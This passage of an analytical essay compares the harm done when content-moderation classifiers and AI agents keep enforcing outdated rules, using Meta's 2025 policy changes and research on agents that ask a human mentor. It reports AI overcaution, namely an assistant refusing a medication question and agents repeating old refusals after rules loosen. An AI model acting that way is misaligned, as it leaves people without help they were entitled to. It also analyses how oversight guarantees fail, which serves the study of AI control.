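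The result depends on the delays, which could easily be different. For about three years, Meta's moderators worked without the exception for prisoners, but the Squidward post also stayed up for more than two and a half years after the ban on Holocaust denial. If the wrong passes in the example also lasted three years, the resulting loss would be 21.9 million units. A company that regularly audited its blocked items might find the wrong blocks within weeks.

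An estimate of the average harm from a wrong pass can also be too low because it was made before a rare disaster. The judge makes 120,000 wrong passes in 60 days. If one of them leads to a disaster that does a million units of harm, the total rises to 2.2 million units, slightly more than the harm from three years of wrong blocks.

### Why a missed tightening can be worse

Overseers often tighten a rule because something it allowed has done harm, so they already have reason to think the newly forbidden items are harmful. Social media posts can do very serious harm. In 2018, Meta acknowledged that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, where the victims included Rohingya Muslims (Fortune, 2025).

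But overseers also loosen rules after discovering harm. Meta wrote its exception for prisoners partly because of concern about Öcalan's imprisonment. And some strict rules are only precautions, like those OpenAI often starts with when it launches a model. The reason for a rule change is therefore a better guide than its direction alone to how much harm missing it would do.

Some harm can't be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. They also describe a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn which is which only by trying them may lock itself into low reward on its first attempt. Correcting a stale judge prevents further wrong passes, but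 it can't repair irreversible harm from earlier ones.

A wrong pass may also harm people who had no part in it. During the riots in Britain in the summer of 2024, Facebook users published three posts advocating violence against immigrants and Muslims, and Meta left them up. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove them because they were likely to incite further violence. Meta had designated the UK a high-risk location on 6 August, after all three posts had appeared, and the Board considered this too late.

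The Board found that Meta was poor at recognising incitement in images, so the case is evidence of the harm wrong passes can cause, not of a stale judge. It also shows a weakness in the harm formula, which gives every day the same weight. The riots were widespread for about a week, so fixing a judge after 60 days would have been too late to prevent any of that violence.

### Why a missed loosening can be worse

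Wrongly blocking a post can do lasting harm too. In another case published with the riot decisions, Meta removed a drag artist's video for containing a term it treated as a banned slur. The artist was using the term about themselves, which Meta's rules expressly allow. The Oversight Board noted that such removals can affect people's livelihoods as well as their freedom of expression.

The number of wrong blocks can be very large. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. If "millions" means at least two million, that is at least 200,000 possible mistakes a day. Meta doesn't say how many came from outdated rules rather than other causes.

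A wrong block can also lead to a lasting penalty, such as an account ban. The owner can no longer post from the account, and updating the judge doesn't lift the ban. In late 2025, Meta said it was reviewing banned accounts partly to make sure it wasn't enforcing "policies that no longer exist".

The harm from an AI assistant's refusal depends on what other help the user can find. The user whose question about amoxicillin went unanswered in the AMARIS experiments could still have asked a pharmacist, but the same refusal would matter more to someone who couldn't reach one. A refusal during a mental health crisis, or while an engineer is trying to stop a cyberattack, could do irreversible harm. Those last two examples are hypothetical, and the amoxicillin example is evidence of a refusal but not of an injury. The evidence of serious harm from wrong passes is stronger.

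Overseers may also learn to ignore a judge that often blocks actions wrongly. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell by about 12 percentage points over a long session. A stale judge sends overseers extra requests about actions that are now allowed, so a missed loosening can lead to wrong passes.

However, tired people don't always become more permissive. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, a drop in specificity that means more false alarms. The Claude Code experiment is closer to the problem of a judge that asks too often.

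A missed tightening is more dangerous when a single wrong pass can do irreparable harm to other people. When errors are small and reversible, the number of errors and the delay matter more, and a missed loosening can do more harm in total.

### An agent that asks when it is unsure

An AI agent can avoid some dangerous mistakes by asking a person before it acts. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that does this and call the person its "mentor". The agent weights many models of the world by how well each has predicted events so far. It keeps just enough of the highest-weighted models for their combined weight to exceed a threshold β, such as 95%. It then judges each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of those models, and looks for the plan that does best on this measure.

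Before each action, the agent also estimates the reward the mentor would get, using one model of the world and one model of the mentor, picked at random in proportion to their weights. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened. The argument uses an imaginary model that matches the real world until the event happens, after which reward is zero forever. No observation before the event can rule this model out. If the agent keeps it among the models it considers, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward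 of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or lets the mentor decide.

The probability that the agent causes the event without its mentor is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the weight the agent initially gave to that imaginary model. With β = 0.9999 and w = 0.01, the limit is 1%.

Now suppose the agent has often deleted old log files with its mentor's approval, and the overseers then forbid this. The guarantee doesn't cover deleting logs, because it has happened before. The overseers could define the event as deleting logs after the date of the new rule, which has never happened. But w would then be the weight the agent had given in advance to a disaster beginning on that date. If that weight was one in a million, the formula would give an upper limit of 100 on the probability, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

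By then the agent also rarely asks questions, so it has few chances to hear about the new rule. It could learn from lower rewards after breaking the rule, but a stale reward model would keep giving it the same rewards as before.

After the rules are loosened, a newly allowed action may never have happened, so the agent still treats it as a possible disaster. It may ask its mentor about a question the overseers have already settled. If each answer took 30 seconds, 2,000 such questions a day would take nearly 17 hours of human attention. But if the mentor takes the action and reward continues, the agent can rule out the model that predicted disaster. One answer can correct the mistake if the mentor knows the new rules and the reward reflects them. The agent could also choose something else without asking, and then nobody would get the chance to correct the mistake.

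The algorithm that Plaut and colleagues propose picks an action and compares the current situation with earlier ones in which the mentor chose that action. If none is close enough, it asks the mentor. Their proof assumes that the mentor follows the same rules throughout. After a tightening, a newly forbidden action can still look familiar, so the agent takes it without asking. After a loosening, the agent may repeat an old refusal for the same reason, again without asking.

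The algorithm also asks the mentor some questions at random, which could reveal a rule change. In the simplest case, where a single number describes each situation, it would ask about 31,600 random questions in a million steps. If 2,000 of those steps involved newly forbidden actions, the mentor's answers would contradict the agent about 63 times. Each answer would come after the algorithm had picked its action for that step, so it couldn't change that action. But a designer could use the contradictions as a warning that the rules have changed.

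Systems that divide cases between a classifier and a human expert have a related weakness. Mou and colleagues propose a system that tracks how often the expert has recently been right and sends the expert fewer cases when that rate falls. They assume that the correct answers don't change. After a rule change in either direction, a stale classifier might be 99% confident in its old verdict and keep the case from an expert who would be right 95% of the time. If the system checks the expert against old labels, an expert who adopts the new rules will appear to be getting worse.

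### Meta's relaxation of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a return to the company's "roots around free expression". In his video, transcribed as Zuckerberg (2025), *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, he complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship.

Meta made two changes that affect its judges differently. It loosened its written rules to allow some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people that it had restricted. It also reduced automated enforcement of the rules it kept. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, automated systems would concentrate on severe violations, such as terrorism and drugs, and Meta would review less severe ones only after someone reported them. In the United States, Meta also replaced its fact-checking programme with notes written by users.

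An out-of-date classifier would have kept blocking posts that the new rules allowed. But reducing automated enforcement lets through more posts that are still forbidden, even if every classifier is up to date. In its first-quarter report, Meta said it had audited its automated systems and temporarily turned off those that made too many mistakes so it could work on them. It had also used more signals to make other classifiers more accurate, required more confidence before removing a post, and sometimes added layers of review.

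Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States had halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. Appeals and restored posts also fell in the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began.

A company can halve its mistaken removals by removing half as many posts, without becoming more accurate. If 15% of removals are wrong, cutting removals from a million to 500,000 cuts mistakes from 150,000 to 75,000. Social Media Today criticised Meta's figures similarly, arguing that less enforcement produces fewer mistaken removals and more harm. Meta reported acting on less content in many areas.

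Precision avoids this problem because removing fewer posts with the same accuracy doesn't change it. Meta's estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80% to 90%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. That suggests a modest improvement, though the comparison is rough because the earlier estimate left out action against large spam attacks.

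The improvement wasn't steady either. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 very briefly more than doubled the number of mistaken removals.

Meta measures harmful content by prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content its rules forbid. Most categories changed little at first. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Violent and graphic content on Facebook changed more.

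| Period | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | Starting point |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased | Efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers labelled the samples |
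| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's own explanations for the first half of 2025 are the clearest evidence that reducing wrong blocks led to more wrong passes. Meta responded to the second-quarter increase with further measures, including better guidance for enforcement. The change in labelling makes the later figures difficult to compare with those from before the third quarter, so they don't show that the January changes tripled the amount of violent content.

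### Critics of the change and Meta's replies

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told Fortune that he was more worried about the changes to rules on harmful content than about the end of fact-checking. He objected to Meta waiting for user reports before acting on self-harm, bullying and harassment. In the first quarter, the share of content that Meta acted on before anyone reported it fell in a range of areas.

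The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta reduced content moderation. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Social Media Today. Ynetnews reported in *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

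In The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), a Meta spokesman answered that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". He said Meta couldn't address the report's claims because it hadn't received the report before publication, although the news agency AFP had sent Meta a copy.

Both sides' figures could be right, because hostility towards 100 politicians can increase sharply without noticeably changing an average across all of Facebook. The CCDH comparison can't separate the effects of Meta's changes from those of the political events of 2025, and counts of abusive comments also rise if people post more comments. Threats of violence were forbidden both before and after January, so if Meta's changes caused the increase, they did so through weaker enforcement, not through a classifier that applied old rules.

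A loosening also changes what prevalence measures. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 views go to forbidden posts, and the new rules allow posts that account for 30 of those views. Prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.07%, although users see the same posts. If views of the posts that are still forbidden then rise from 70 to 100, prevalence returns to 0.10%. The company could truthfully report that prevalence is no higher than before the loosening, even though views of posts it still forbids have risen by 43%.

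SMEX, a digital rights group, argued that even small increases in prevalence could hide larger ones, because Meta now detects fewer violations. That objection is weaker, since Meta estimates prevalence from samples labeled by people, not from what its classifiers detect.

EFF, another digital rights group, welcomed Meta's recognition that automated systems had made many mistakes, including the removal of LGBTQ+ content. But it criticised Meta for loosening its rules selectively, particularly by allowing more speech against LGBTQ+ people. The Oversight Board said that Meta had announced the changes "hastily" and hadn't published any prior assessment of their effects on human rights. It asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would do more harm in countries in crisis. Meta (2025) left the January changes out of its human rights report for 2024.

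Meta's published summaries don't include the number of posts its classifiers wrongly removed under the rules it had just relaxed. Meta also reports wrong blocks as a share of removals but harmful content as a share of views. Without a common unit of harm, nobody can use these figures in the formula to calculate whether the change did more harm than good.

### What interim checks cost

Retraining a judge takes time, so overseers may want a second check on its verdicts until the new version is ready. On the invented platform, checking for wrong passes would mean reviewing 980,000 items a day, while checking for wrong blocks would mean reviewing only 20,000. If a slow reasoning model took 13 seconds per item, the platform would need about 147 copies running continuously to check the passes and three to check the blocks.

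Suppose the second check also makes mistakes, giving the wrong verdict on 1% of the items it sees, and that a wrong pass still counts as a loss of 10 units and a wrong block as a loss of 1. The platform can save effort by checking only the items that the rule change is likely to affect. After the tightening, a search selects 9,800 passed items, including 1,500 of the 2,000 newly forbidden ones. After the loosening, 5,000 of the 20,000 blocks are based on the relaxed clause, including those of all 2,000 newly allowed items.

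| Items checked each day | Errors corrected | New errors | Net harm prevented per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 980,000 passes after a tightening | 1,980 wrong passes | 9,780 wrong blocks | 10,020 units |
| 9,800 passes selected by a search | 1,485 wrong passes | 83 wrong blocks | 14,767 units |
| All 20,000 blocks after a loosening | 1,980 wrong blocks | 180 wrong passes | 180 units |
| 5,000 blocks under the relaxed clause | 1,980 wrong blocks | 30 wrong passes | 1,680 units |

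Checking every block takes little work but prevents almost no net harm, because each forbidden item released does as much harm as ten wrong blocks. Whether the rules are tightened or loosened, the narrower check prevents more harm with less work. After a tightening, the search takes less work than checking every block would after a loosening, though it still misses 500 wrong passes a day.

A platform could instead switch off the stale judge for the relaxed clause, as Meta did with automated systems that made too many mistakes. In the example, this would end 2,000 wrong blocks a day but release 3,000 items that are still forbidden. It would prevent 2,000 units of harm and cause 30,000, so leaving the judge running would be better.

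A second check must also receive the items it is meant to catch. Meta has begun using language models to remove posts from reviewers' queues when the models are highly confident that a post breaks no rule. After a tightening, an out-of-date model could remove newly forbidden posts from the queue before a reviewer saw them. The platform would have to update that model first, or send every post in the affected category to a reviewer until it did.
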